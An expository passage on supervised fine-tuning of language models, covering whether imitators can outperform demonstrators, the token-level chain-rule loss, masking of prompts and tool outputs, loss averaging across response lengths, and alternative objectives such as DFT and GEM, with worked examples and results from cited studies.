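Held-out loss predicted the final ranking better than accuracy did. Mistral's accuracy after SFT, for example, kept improving for up to four epochs, but its performance after RL levelled off after two. Held-out loss works only for comparing runs on the same dataset. With different datasets, the loss also reflects how far each training set differs from the validation set, so Kang and colleagues relied on the 64-attempt measure instead. They also left Qwen3 out of the correlations, because its performance after RL was nearly the same whatever SFT it had received.

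The results are compatible because a rising held-out loss indicates that the model has concentrated its probability on fewer responses than the demonstrator would give. This can improve a single answer, but it leaves RL with less variety to work with. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a study of 3-billion-parameter models on the mathematics of wireless signals, the held-out loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 during SFT and then rose to about 0.71, while the training loss kept falling. The researchers attributed the rise to over-training and began RL from an intermediate checkpoint to preserve variety.

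### Can an imitator outperform its demonstrators?

If the ideal clone copies the demonstrators' distribution, it seems that it should copy their success rate too. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove this for the simplest case. Let $k$ experts each answer an equal share of every kind of question. The clone's distribution is the average of theirs, and average reward is linear in the distribution, so

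$$R(\text{clone}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert } i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert } i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member. Sampled at temperature 1, the clone never beats the best expert.

Lowering the temperature removes this limit, because it favours the most common answer. If 70% of the demonstrators get each question right, sampling from a perfect clone gives the right answer 70% of the time, but always taking the likeliest answer gives it every time. This can work even with a single unreliable demonstrator. Someone who plays the best of ten moves one time in ten, and otherwise picks at random from all ten, chooses the best move 19% of the time and each other move only 9% of the time, so the likeliest move is still the best one.

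The vote works only if the errors do not coincide. In each row below, the demonstrators are right 70% of the time on average.

| How right and wrong answers fall | Sampling | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% are right on every question | 70% | 100% |
| All are right on 70% of questions and all make the same mistake on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| 90% are right on six questions in ten and 40% on the others, where the rest all make the same mistake | 70% | 60% |
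| As above, but on the harder questions the mistakes split evenly between three wrong answers | 70% | 100% |

In the third row, taking the likeliest answer makes the clone worse than its average demonstrator, because the most common answer to the harder questions is a shared misconception. In the last row, 40% is enough to make the correct answer the likeliest, because no single mistake gets more than 20%.

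Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained separate models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to continue written game records one character at a time, and were given no board, no rules and no reward for winning. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which five attempts failed to produce a legal move.

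With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, neither surpassed the players it was trained on. In 100 games by the weakest model, low temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. Most of the gain came from relatively few moves, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders.

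The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players at any temperature. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Consistent with this, moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three datasets and leaves out most middle-game positions, because they occur only once.

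Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the voting effect in a setting where they could control the experts' errors. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew 20% of it and made independent mistakes about the rest. After fine-tuning on paragraphs from 100 such experts, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most likely continuation, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1.

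They also point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and they describe another way to exceed the ceiling, without a vote. It requires people to write mostly about what they know, which breaks the assumption of equal shares. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each scores 70% on an even mix of the two. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal answers and the doctor writes 80% of the medical ones, a perfect clone scores 82% even at temperature 1, because it imitates the lawyer more often on legal questions and the doctor more often on medical ones.

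Language adds a difficulty because a correct explanation can take many forms, whereas a chess move has one standard notation. If the 70% who are right use ten different wordings equally often and the 30% who are wrong all write the same sentence, the most likely single response is the wrong one. Sampling several responses and taking the most common final answer avoids this problem but requires more computation.

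For a typical SFT dataset, the most important question is whether the teacher model makes mistakes at random or repeats the same ones. QwQ-32B, for example, wrote most of Olmo 3's mathematics responses. If its mistakes are random, a student that takes the most likely answer can outscore a single attempt by QwQ-32B, though QwQ-32B could make the same gain by taking the most common answer across several attempts. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student learns it unless a filter has removed it from the data. Zhang and colleagues claim only that low temperature removes errors, not that it produces solutions no expert could find.

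A pretrained student can also exceed its demonstrations by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B only on responses in which a larger model had reached the wrong final answer. A model that imitated those responses perfectly would get every one of those problems wrong. Yet after 16 passes the student scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 37.3% for a student trained only on correct responses. The researchers suggest that the wrong responses may come from harder problems and still contain useful reasoning. The base model had also already been trained on plenty of worked mathematics.

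A weak teacher did limit the student's accuracy when training ran longer. With solutions from a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, quadrupling the number of updates lowered the student's best average accuracy from 21.6% to 20.8%. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase in updates raised it from 26.1% to 35.5%.

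## Splitting the objective into tokens

A network outputs probabilities for one token at a time, while maximum likelihood training maximizes the probability of whole responses. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a response given its prompt is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

### The chain rule

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. To apply this to text, let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of a demonstrated response, with the end marker as the last. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model's response to prompt $x$ starts with the first $t$ of these tokens. Then $q_0 = 1$, and $q_T$ is the probability of the complete response:

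$$\pi(y \mid x) = q_T = \frac{q_1}{q_0} \times \frac{q_2}{q_1} \times \cdots \times \frac{q_T}{q_{T-1}}$$

Everything between $q_0$ and $q_T$ cancels. Each fraction is the probability of one more token given the prompt and all earlier tokens, written $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and this is what the softmax outputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

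Take the prompt "What should I name my cat?" and the demonstrated response "Call it Turnip", which has four tokens including the end marker.

| Token | Probability given all earlier text | Probability of the response so far | Loss (nats) | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 13% |
| it | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.105 | 3% |
| Turnip | 0.05 | 0.027 | 2.996 | 78% |
| end of response | 0.8 | 0.0216 | 0.223 | 6% |

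The four losses add up to 3.835 nats, or $-\log 0.0216$, with a mean of 0.959 nats per token. Developers often report the perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the mean loss, here 2.61. A model that spread its probability evenly over 2.61 tokens at every step would have the same mean loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

The sum is exact even when the tokens depend on each other. If a model writes "New" half the time and always follows it with "York", the probability of "New York" is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Assuming independence would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because "York" has a probability of 0.5 when the first word is unknown. The sum covers one particular sequence of tokens, so the loss leaves out any other way of splitting the same text into tokens.

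Papers write the objective in one of two forms, which are equal. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to diagnose failures in multi-agent systems and defines the loss as the negative log probability of the entire diagnosis. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as a sum over tokens.

In the example, nearly four fifths of the loss comes from the cat's name, though hundreds of other names would have worked as well. Ishmam and Marino found a similar imbalance when a large model corrected the failed steps of their small web agent. The corrections had several times the perplexity of the agent's own text, mainly because of how the larger model worded its reasoning. The commands that fixed the failures accounted for only a few percent of the loss.

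### Teacher forcing

The loss on "Turnip" uses the context "Call it", and the loss on the end marker uses "Call it Turnip". Both contexts come from the demonstration, even though the model would have produced a different third token 95% of the time. Williams and Zipser named this technique teacher forcing in 1989, in work on recurrent networks, where they replaced the network's previous output with the correct one.

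Teacher forcing may look like a shortcut, but the chain rule contains exactly these contexts, so the result is the true log loss of the response. The forward KL divergence splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p} \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Each term compares the demonstrator's and the model's probabilities for the next token, given what the demonstrator has written so far. A model that matches all of these next-token distributions also matches the distribution over whole responses. But when an imperfect model is used, it has to continue from its own text rather than the demonstrator's, and this mismatch can let errors build up.

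Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, compute all the terms in one pass by processing every position in parallel. A restriction called the causal mask stops each position from using later ones, so the prediction after "Call" depends only on the prompt and "Call", even though "it Turnip" is already in the input. One pass over a 1,000-token response gives 1,000 predictions. Generating the same response normally takes 1,000 passes in sequence, because each pass uses the token produced by the one before. Recurrent networks had to process the text in order even during training.

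A training step needs only a few lines:

```
for tokens, mask in batches:        # prompt, response, end marker
    logits  = model(tokens)         # one pass, all positions
    logits  = logits[:, :-1]        # shift: the output at position t
    targets = tokens[:, 1:]         # predicts the token at t + 1
    mask    = mask[:, 1:]           # 1 for response tokens, else 0
    losses  = -log_softmax(logits) at targets
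    loss    = sum(losses * mask) / sum(mask)
    update the parameters to lower loss
```

Without the shift, the network would predict a token it can already see, so the loss would fall almost to zero and the model would learn nothing useful. Some libraries apply the shift automatically, so a developer who also shifts by hand trains the model to predict the token after the next one.

The mask removes from the loss the prompt and any padding, the filler tokens that make all rows in a batch equally long. A prompt token with a mask of 0 is not a target, but it remains in the context. Training still changes how the network processes the prompt, because its predictions of the response depend on that processing.

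### The end marker

The end marker contributes only 6% of the loss in the example, but it matters because it distinguishes a complete response from the start of a longer one. The model begins its response with "Call it Turnip" with probability 0.027, and gives exactly that response with probability 0.0216. The remaining 0.0054 is the probability of longer responses, such as "Call it Turnip, after the vegetable".

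If the mask leaves out the marker, no demonstration teaches the model when to stop. It may answer correctly and then keep writing until it reaches the length limit, adding a second answer or inventing the user's next question. If the marker has a probability of 1% at every position after the answer, the model writes 99 unwanted tokens on average.

This mistake is easy to make when the same token is used for padding and as the end marker, because a mask that drops all padding also drops the marker. The mask in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) explicitly includes the tokens that end the assistant's turn.

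### Averaging over long and short responses

The chain rule determines the loss on one response, but developers still have to choose how to combine responses of different lengths. For example, if a batch has one response of 10 tokens at 2 nats per token and another of 1,000 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, their total losses are 20 and 500 nats.

Averaging per token divides the combined loss by the total number of tokens, 1,010. Averaging per response takes the mean loss within each response, then averages the two means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes both rules for reinforcement learning, along with a third that divides each response's total loss by the same maximum length, here 1,000.

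| Rule | Batch loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Long response's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.515 | 1/1,010 | 1/1,010 | 99% |
| Per response | 1.25 | 1/20 | 1/2,000 | 50% |
| Fixed length | 0.26 | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 99% |

Maximum likelihood gives every token in the dataset equal weight. Averaging the loss within each response gives tokens in shorter responses more weight, which can change which model is best. If demonstrators answer a prompt with a 10-token response half the time and a 1,000-token response half the time, maximum likelihood leads to a 50/50 split. Under per-response averaging, each token in the short response has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the short response 100/101 of the probability, or about 99%. The bias arises at the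 first token where the two responses differ.

Still, there is good reason to average per response, because long responses can otherwise outweigh short ones. In the Beam mixture, for example, safety demonstrations are so short that the choice of rule could change their weight about ninefold. Some developers use both rules. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes two stages of SFT. The first averages over all output tokens, and the second averages per conversation to limit the influence of long outputs.

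Software can also switch between the rules by accident. When a batch does not fit in memory, the software splits it into pieces, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameters) for each piece, and combines the gradients before updating the model. This technique, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. But if the software averages over the tokens in each piece and then averages those means, tokens in shorter pieces count for more. With one response per piece, this amounts to per-response averaging even if the developer chose per-token averaging, and the loss in the example becomes 1.25 instead of 0.515.

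In October 2024, developers found this error in common training libraries, including Hugging Face's Transformers. The fix is to sum the token losses from all the pieces and divide once by the total number of counted tokens.

A milder form of the problem remains between batches. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, points out that averaging within each batch gives more weight to tokens in batches with fewer tokens. To test the effect, the researchers divided each batch's total loss by the same constant. They also caution that weights in the loss do not translate directly into changes to the parameters. They used AdamW, which rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a token with 100 times the weight need not have 100 times the effect.

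### Masking prompts and tool outputs

In a conversation, the usual mask is 1 for everything the assistant wrote and 0 for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's turns and the results of tool calls. For an agent's transcript, this follows from the definition of behavioural cloning. Let $a_t$ be the agent's whole turn at step $t$, $o_t$ the tool's reply, and $h_t$ everything before the turn. By the chain rule, the log probability of the transcript, given the task, is

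$$\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The second sum depends on the browser or terminal, not on the agent's policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But a language model uses the same parameters to predict its own turns and the tool's replies, so training on the replies can still change what the model does.

Developers also give practical reasons for masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that loss on prompts wastes part of the training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that training on tool results teaches the model to invent them, so a web agent might write its own confirmation page instead of reading the real one. The loss still falls smoothly, so the problem shows up only when someone looks at the model's output.

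A mask can also keep incorrect text out of the loss. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* includes incorrect responses in its training data, each followed by a tag that marks it as unverified. Only the tag counts in the loss, so the model learns to label incorrect responses without being trained to write them.

The choice of mask can distort comparisons between datasets. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares training on answers alone with training on written-out reasoning, using mathematics problems in Bangla. It masks the prompts in both conditions to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the mask.

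### Does loss on the prompt help?

Until early January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers give prompt tokens a fractional weight in the loss, with a default of 0.01. The documentation suggested that this could stabilise training when responses were short. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) tested the claim by fine-tuning two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three versions of the Alpaca dataset, using ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, and scoring the resulting 60 models on thirteen benchmarks.

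They found that the prompt weight had a statistically significant effect only for the dataset whose responses averaged 8% of the length of the prompts. For that dataset, the fitted curve peaked at a weight of about 0.24, but results varied widely between tasks. Scores on long answers rose steadily as the weight approached 1, gaining around 20 percentage points. Gains on multiple-choice questions and short answers were below 2 points.

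The results did not support the stability explanation. Small non-zero weights on the prompt loss made the training loss less steady, but they kept the parameters closer to those of the pretrained model. Huerta-Enochian and Ko concluded that prompt loss works as regularisation, which limits how closely the model fits the training data.

*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave prompt and response tokens equal weight. The table shows some of its results for Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval 1.0, as the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

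| Training set | Examples | Prompt masked | Prompt in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.42 | 9.78 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.20 | 44.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.54 | 30.77 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.06 | 32.94 |

The largest relative gain, a doubling, came from a model that lost more than 95% of its comparisons before the change. Shi and colleagues found that prompt loss helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. LIMA was the smallest dataset and gained nothing on this test, which fits poorly with the finding about few examples. The evidence for that finding comes mainly from a separate experiment in which they drew samples of different sizes from one large dataset.

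For models trained on LIMA, including the prompt in the training objective raised the loss on response tokens from 1.37 to 1.45 on the training data, but lowered it from 1.32 to 1.17 on a different dataset. This suggests less overfitting, which supports the regularisation explanation.

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger search. They varied the prompt weight and the response weight separately in steps of 0.2, which gave 35 usable settings. They trained five models on three datasets at every setting, producing 525 fine-tuned models. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for responses, did not have the best average score on five benchmarks for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average.

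These results are weaker evidence against masking than they seem. If all 35 settings were equally good and each winner were random, any given setting would still miss first place in all 15 pairs about 65% of the time. The 6.55% advantage is also partly luck, because the best of the 35 settings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure its advantage. The gains were below 5% in nine of the 15 pairs, although a few exceeded 10%, and Mistral-7B gained 20% on one dataset.

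The breakdown by benchmark even favours masking the prompt. Across 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, a setting with a prompt weight above zero was best in 43, and a setting that masked the prompt was best in the other 32. But 30 of the 35 settings had a prompt weight above zero, so by chance alone they would have been best in about 64.

The weight on prompt tokens has probably lost most of its importance for present-day reasoning data. If a prompt has 200 tokens and its response has 10,000, the prompt makes up about 2% of the text. Huerta-Enochian and Ko had already found that developers can ignore the prompt weight when responses are long. The weight on tool outputs can still matter, because they can make up nearly half of an agent's transcript.

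### Does loss on tool outputs help?

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this on 50,000 recordings of a model working at the command line, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They fine-tuned two versions of each of two Qwen3 models, one with the output masked and one with it included in the loss, and then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that the models solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 16 attempts.

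| Model and stage | One attempt, output masked | One attempt, output in loss | 16 attempts, output masked | 16 attempts, output in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after SFT | 4.5 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| 4B after RL | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B after SFT | 9.2 | 7.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 8B after RL | 12.3 | 11.0 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

After SFT, training on the output made little difference to the smaller model and slightly hurt the larger one. After RL, it helped the smaller model, while the larger one was less likely to solve a task in a single attempt but solved more tasks within 16 attempts. On a separate set of code-editing tasks, the smaller model's single-attempt score after RL was 13.9% with the output in the loss and 9.7% without.

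Training on actions alone left the models worse at predicting terminal output than they were before SFT. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues think that keeping this ability preserves a wider range of plausible commands for RL to try. Models trained first on terminal output and then on actions did not get the same benefit.

The results are still uncertain. The standard errors are about 0.4 to 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.2 to 1.4 points for 16 attempts. They include only the variation between attempts at the same tasks, not the variation between training runs.

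The scores after SFT do not suggest that training on tool outputs ruined the models, despite Verma's warning. This is probably because the models still learned to end their turn after a command. The software then runs the command and inserts the real output. A model that fails to end its turn could write the output itself, and training on tool outputs would make the invented output more convincing.

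### Properties of the whole response

The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, but the correctness of a response can't be split up this way. Suppose a demonstrated program computes an average with the line "return total / count". If the model assigns the division sign a probability of 0.98, the loss on that token is only 0.02 nats, yet replacing it with a multiplication sign would make the program wrong. The name "total" might have a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 1.61 nats, although "sum_so_far" would work just as well if the earlier lines used it too.

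Woodward and colleagues typically test each finished physics function on five inputs, and by default every result must match the reference to within one millionth. They do not grade half-written functions or the individual tokens in them.

The difference is also visible in the formulas. If $C$ is the set of all correct responses, the model's probability of answering correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{y \in C} \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

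Taking the logarithm splits each product into tokens, but it does not split a sum of products. SFT on one demonstration raises a single term of this sum, which may be tiny. A model could solve a problem 60% of the time, in thousands of different ways, while giving the demonstrated solution a probability of $10^{-20}$. Proofs are similar, because one invalid step can make an argument invalid even if every other line is correct. Wu and colleagues therefore contrast SFT, which does not directly optimise such "non-local objectives", with reinforcement learning that gives one reward to the finished response.

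One way to estimate how a single token affects the chance of success is to have a model complete the response many times from just before the token and many times from just after it. If 60% of the completions that start before the token succeed, and 20% of those that start after it do, the token lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points. That figure depends on which model writes the completions, since a stronger one might correct the mistake.

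## How much each token counts in training

Averaging per token gives every response token the same weight in the loss, but some tokens change the model far more than others because the logarithm is steepest at low probabilities.

### The push on each logit

Suppose the observed next token is $y$. Substituting the softmax into the log loss gives

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient with respect to the logit $z_i$ is then

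$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_y - 1 & \text{if } i = y \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises the observed token's logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the decreases add up to the increase. If a demonstration continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", which has a probability of 0.844, the logit of "Paris" rises by 0.156, while those of "Lyon" and "a" fall by 0.114 and 0.042. If the demonstration continues with "a" instead, as in "a city on the Seine", the logit of "a" rises by 0.958 and that of "Paris" falls by 0.844, although "Paris" was also a good answer.

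An alternative is to maximise the probability itself instead of its logarithm. This multiplies the gradient by $p_y$, so the push on the observed token becomes $p_y(1 - p_y)$. For the response "Call it Turnip", the two objectives compare as follows:

| Token | Probability | Push, log loss | Share | Push, plain probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.6 | 0.40 | 24% | 0.24 | 45% |
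| it | 0.9 | 0.10 | 6% | 0.09 | 17% |
| Turnip | 0.05 | 0.95 | 58% | 0.0475 | 9% |
| end of response | 0.8 | 0.20 | 12% | 0.16 | 30% |

Each token's share of the update matters more than the absolute size of its push, because a higher learning rate would scale every push equally. The cat's name dominates the update under log loss but hardly counts under plain probability, which gives the largest pushes to tokens with probabilities near one half.

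The two objectives also lead to different models when demonstrators disagree. Suppose again that 60% of them answer A and 40% answer B, and let $p$ be the model's probability of A. Under log loss, the average push on A's logit is $0.6(1-p) - 0.4p = 0.6 - p$, which reaches zero when the model answers A 60% of the time. Under plain probability it is $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which stays positive until the model always answers A. Maximising plain probability therefore trains the model towards the demonstrators' most common answer, whereas minimising forward KL trains it to match their distribution. The effect of maximising plain probability resembles sampling at a very low temperature.

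### Fine-tuning rewritten as a policy gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that the emphasis on unlikely tokens is a defect, and that it helps explain why SFT often generalises less well than reinforcement learning. Their argument has six steps:

1. For a prompt $x$ with demonstrated response $y^*$, SFT moves the parameters along $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$.
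2. The policy gradient, the basic update rule of reinforcement learning, averages $r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ that the model samples, where $r$ is the reward.
3. Multiplying and dividing by the model's probability turns the SFT update into an average over the model's own samples too:

$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

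4. This is a policy gradient whose reward is $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 for anything else.
5. The reward grows without limit as the demonstration becomes less likely. Unlikely demonstrations therefore cause excessively large gradients, unstable training and overfitting.
6. Multiplying the loss by the model's probability, held constant while the software computes the gradient, cancels this factor and gives every demonstration a reward of 1.

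They call the corrected method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). The derivation is still in use, and *GFT* (2026) repeats it in an appendix.

The first four steps are correct, but the fifth does not follow from them. The model writes exactly "Call it Turnip" with probability 0.0216, so the implicit reward for doing so is 1/0.0216, or about 46.3. But a model that learned by sampling would get this reward in only 2.16% of its attempts, so the average reward per attempt would be 46.3 × 0.0216 = 1. A developer who trained this way would see long stretches without any reward and then a sudden large update. SFT avoids that noise because it reads the demonstration from a file. The push on a logit also stays bounded, because $1 - p_y$ never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token is.

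The identity alone therefore doesn't prove instability. The sixth step still changes the relative weight of tokens, as in the table above, and only experiments can show whether the new weights are better.

The derivation of DFT weights each response by its probability, but the probability of a whole response is usually too small to serve as a weight, so Wu and colleagues weight each token by its own probability instead. This amounts to maximising the sum of the token probabilities, which is the expected number of tokens the model would guess correctly given the demonstrator's earlier text. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 15.92% before training, 15.75% after training with whole-response weights, and 31.58% after training with token weights.

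### What DFT gains and loses

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

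DFT scored higher than SFT with every model. On harder tests, SFT sometimes lowered scores. It reduced the smaller Qwen model's score on OlympiadBench from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. Results on code were similar. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's score fell from 62.2 to 54.9 after SFT but rose to 67.7 after DFT.

These scores come from sampling at temperature 1, which favours DFT. DFT trains the model towards the most common continuation, so it will look good when nothing else restrains the sampling. An ordinary SFT model might get part of the same gain from sampling at a lower temperature.

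After DFT, more of the demonstrated tokens had very high probabilities and more had very low ones. The low-probability tokens were mostly words and punctuation such as "the", "let" and commas. In a mathematics solution, it matters little whether the model predicts where the demonstrator put a comma.

DFT did worse than SFT on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, but DFT lowered it to 30.14%. If the model gives the correct date a probability of 0.05, DFT reduces the date's weight in training just as it does for the name of the cat.

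### Strong and weak base models

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, asked when this trade-off is worthwhile. They compared losses from the family

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the log loss, and $\alpha = 1$ gives plain probability. The gradient on the observed token's logit has size $p^\alpha(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 10$, the peak is at 0.91, and a token with a probability of 0.05 has almost no influence.

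In experiments across 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains, the best objective depended on how well the base model already predicted the demonstrations. Before training, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.76, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave them 0.81. The average was around 0.50 for medical reasoning and around 0.01 for puzzles in which large letters are drawn with many small characters. The scores below are average accuracy for mathematics and medicine, and the percentage of exact matches for the puzzles.

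| Task | Model | Before training | Log loss | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

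The push formula explains the last row. At a probability of 0.01, log loss pushes with a strength of 0.99 and plain probability with 0.0099, so a model that starts out giving the correct tokens low probability barely begins to learn with plain probability. Plain probability also made the Qwen model worse here. The similarity between its answers and the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 44.92 to 10.15.

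Other domains fitted the pattern. Plain probability worked better on code, while log loss worked better on instructions in languages with little training data. In general instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 models, the better objective changed from log loss to plain probability as the models grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters. This last comparison is the most convincing because only the model changed, not the data.

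To find out which tokens hurt performance in mathematics, Li, Qiu and colleagues kept the log loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 17.00 to 32.04, close to the 32.75 it reached when trained on plain probability. In another test, training on only the 10% of tokens that the base model predicted best beat standard SFT. The model can learn little mathematics from these tokens, since it already gives them high probability. Much of the gain in this setting therefore seems to come from raising the probability of answers the model can already produce.

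The accompanying theorem is weaker than the experiments. It compares how fast two objectives improve the model at the first instant of training, and it represents a weak model as one that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The diagnostic is more useful for choosing an objective. Before training, a developer can measure the average probability the model gives to the demonstrated tokens, though this can mislead when the model is confidently wrong.

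### Preserving alternatives

DFT changes how much the model learns from an unlikely token. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) change which other tokens lose probability and when they stop losing it. They object that log loss penalises every alternative to the observed token, including good ones. When the demonstration reads "I like coffee", training also lowers the logit of "tea". On a single demonstration, training keeps shifting probability to the observed token until that token has all of it.

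Their method, GEM, replaces the model's probabilities $p_i$ in the logit gradient with a sharpened copy, $q_i \propto p_i^{1/\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 1$ recovers the log loss, and the experiments used $\beta = 0.7$. The table shows the changes for four tokens when the third is observed.

| Token | Probability | Change, log loss | Change, GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
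| 3 (observed) | 0.2 | +0.80 | +0.83 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

GEM takes more probability from the most likely rival token than the likelihood objective does, and less from the least likely one. Its push toward the observed token also weakens sooner as that token becomes more likely. If the observed token has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has the rest, the push is 0.04 under GEM and 0.10 under the likelihood objective.

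With unlimited data, GEM's probabilities become proportional to the demonstrators' probabilities raised to the power $\beta$. If the demonstrators split 60/40, GEM gives a slightly more even 57/43, while maximizing plain probability would give 100/0.

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chat data with each objective. GEM made responses more varied but left the quality of single responses about the same (24.9 against 24.5 for chat, 32.6 against 32.7 for code). GEM helped more with repeated sampling. With 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the share solved at least once rose from 75.5% to 82.5%, or about eleven more problems. When a reward model chose the best of 32 chat responses, the win rate against GPT-4 rose by 3.1 points. GEM also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, with an average drop of 0.3 points on six general tests, against 1.5 for log loss.

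In the ideal case, sampling a model trained with log loss at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, would produce the same spread as GEM. In practice, log loss can make a model overconfident, and raising the temperature afterwards also makes bad tokens more likely. According to Li, Chen and colleagues, other ways of adding variety often reduce quality.

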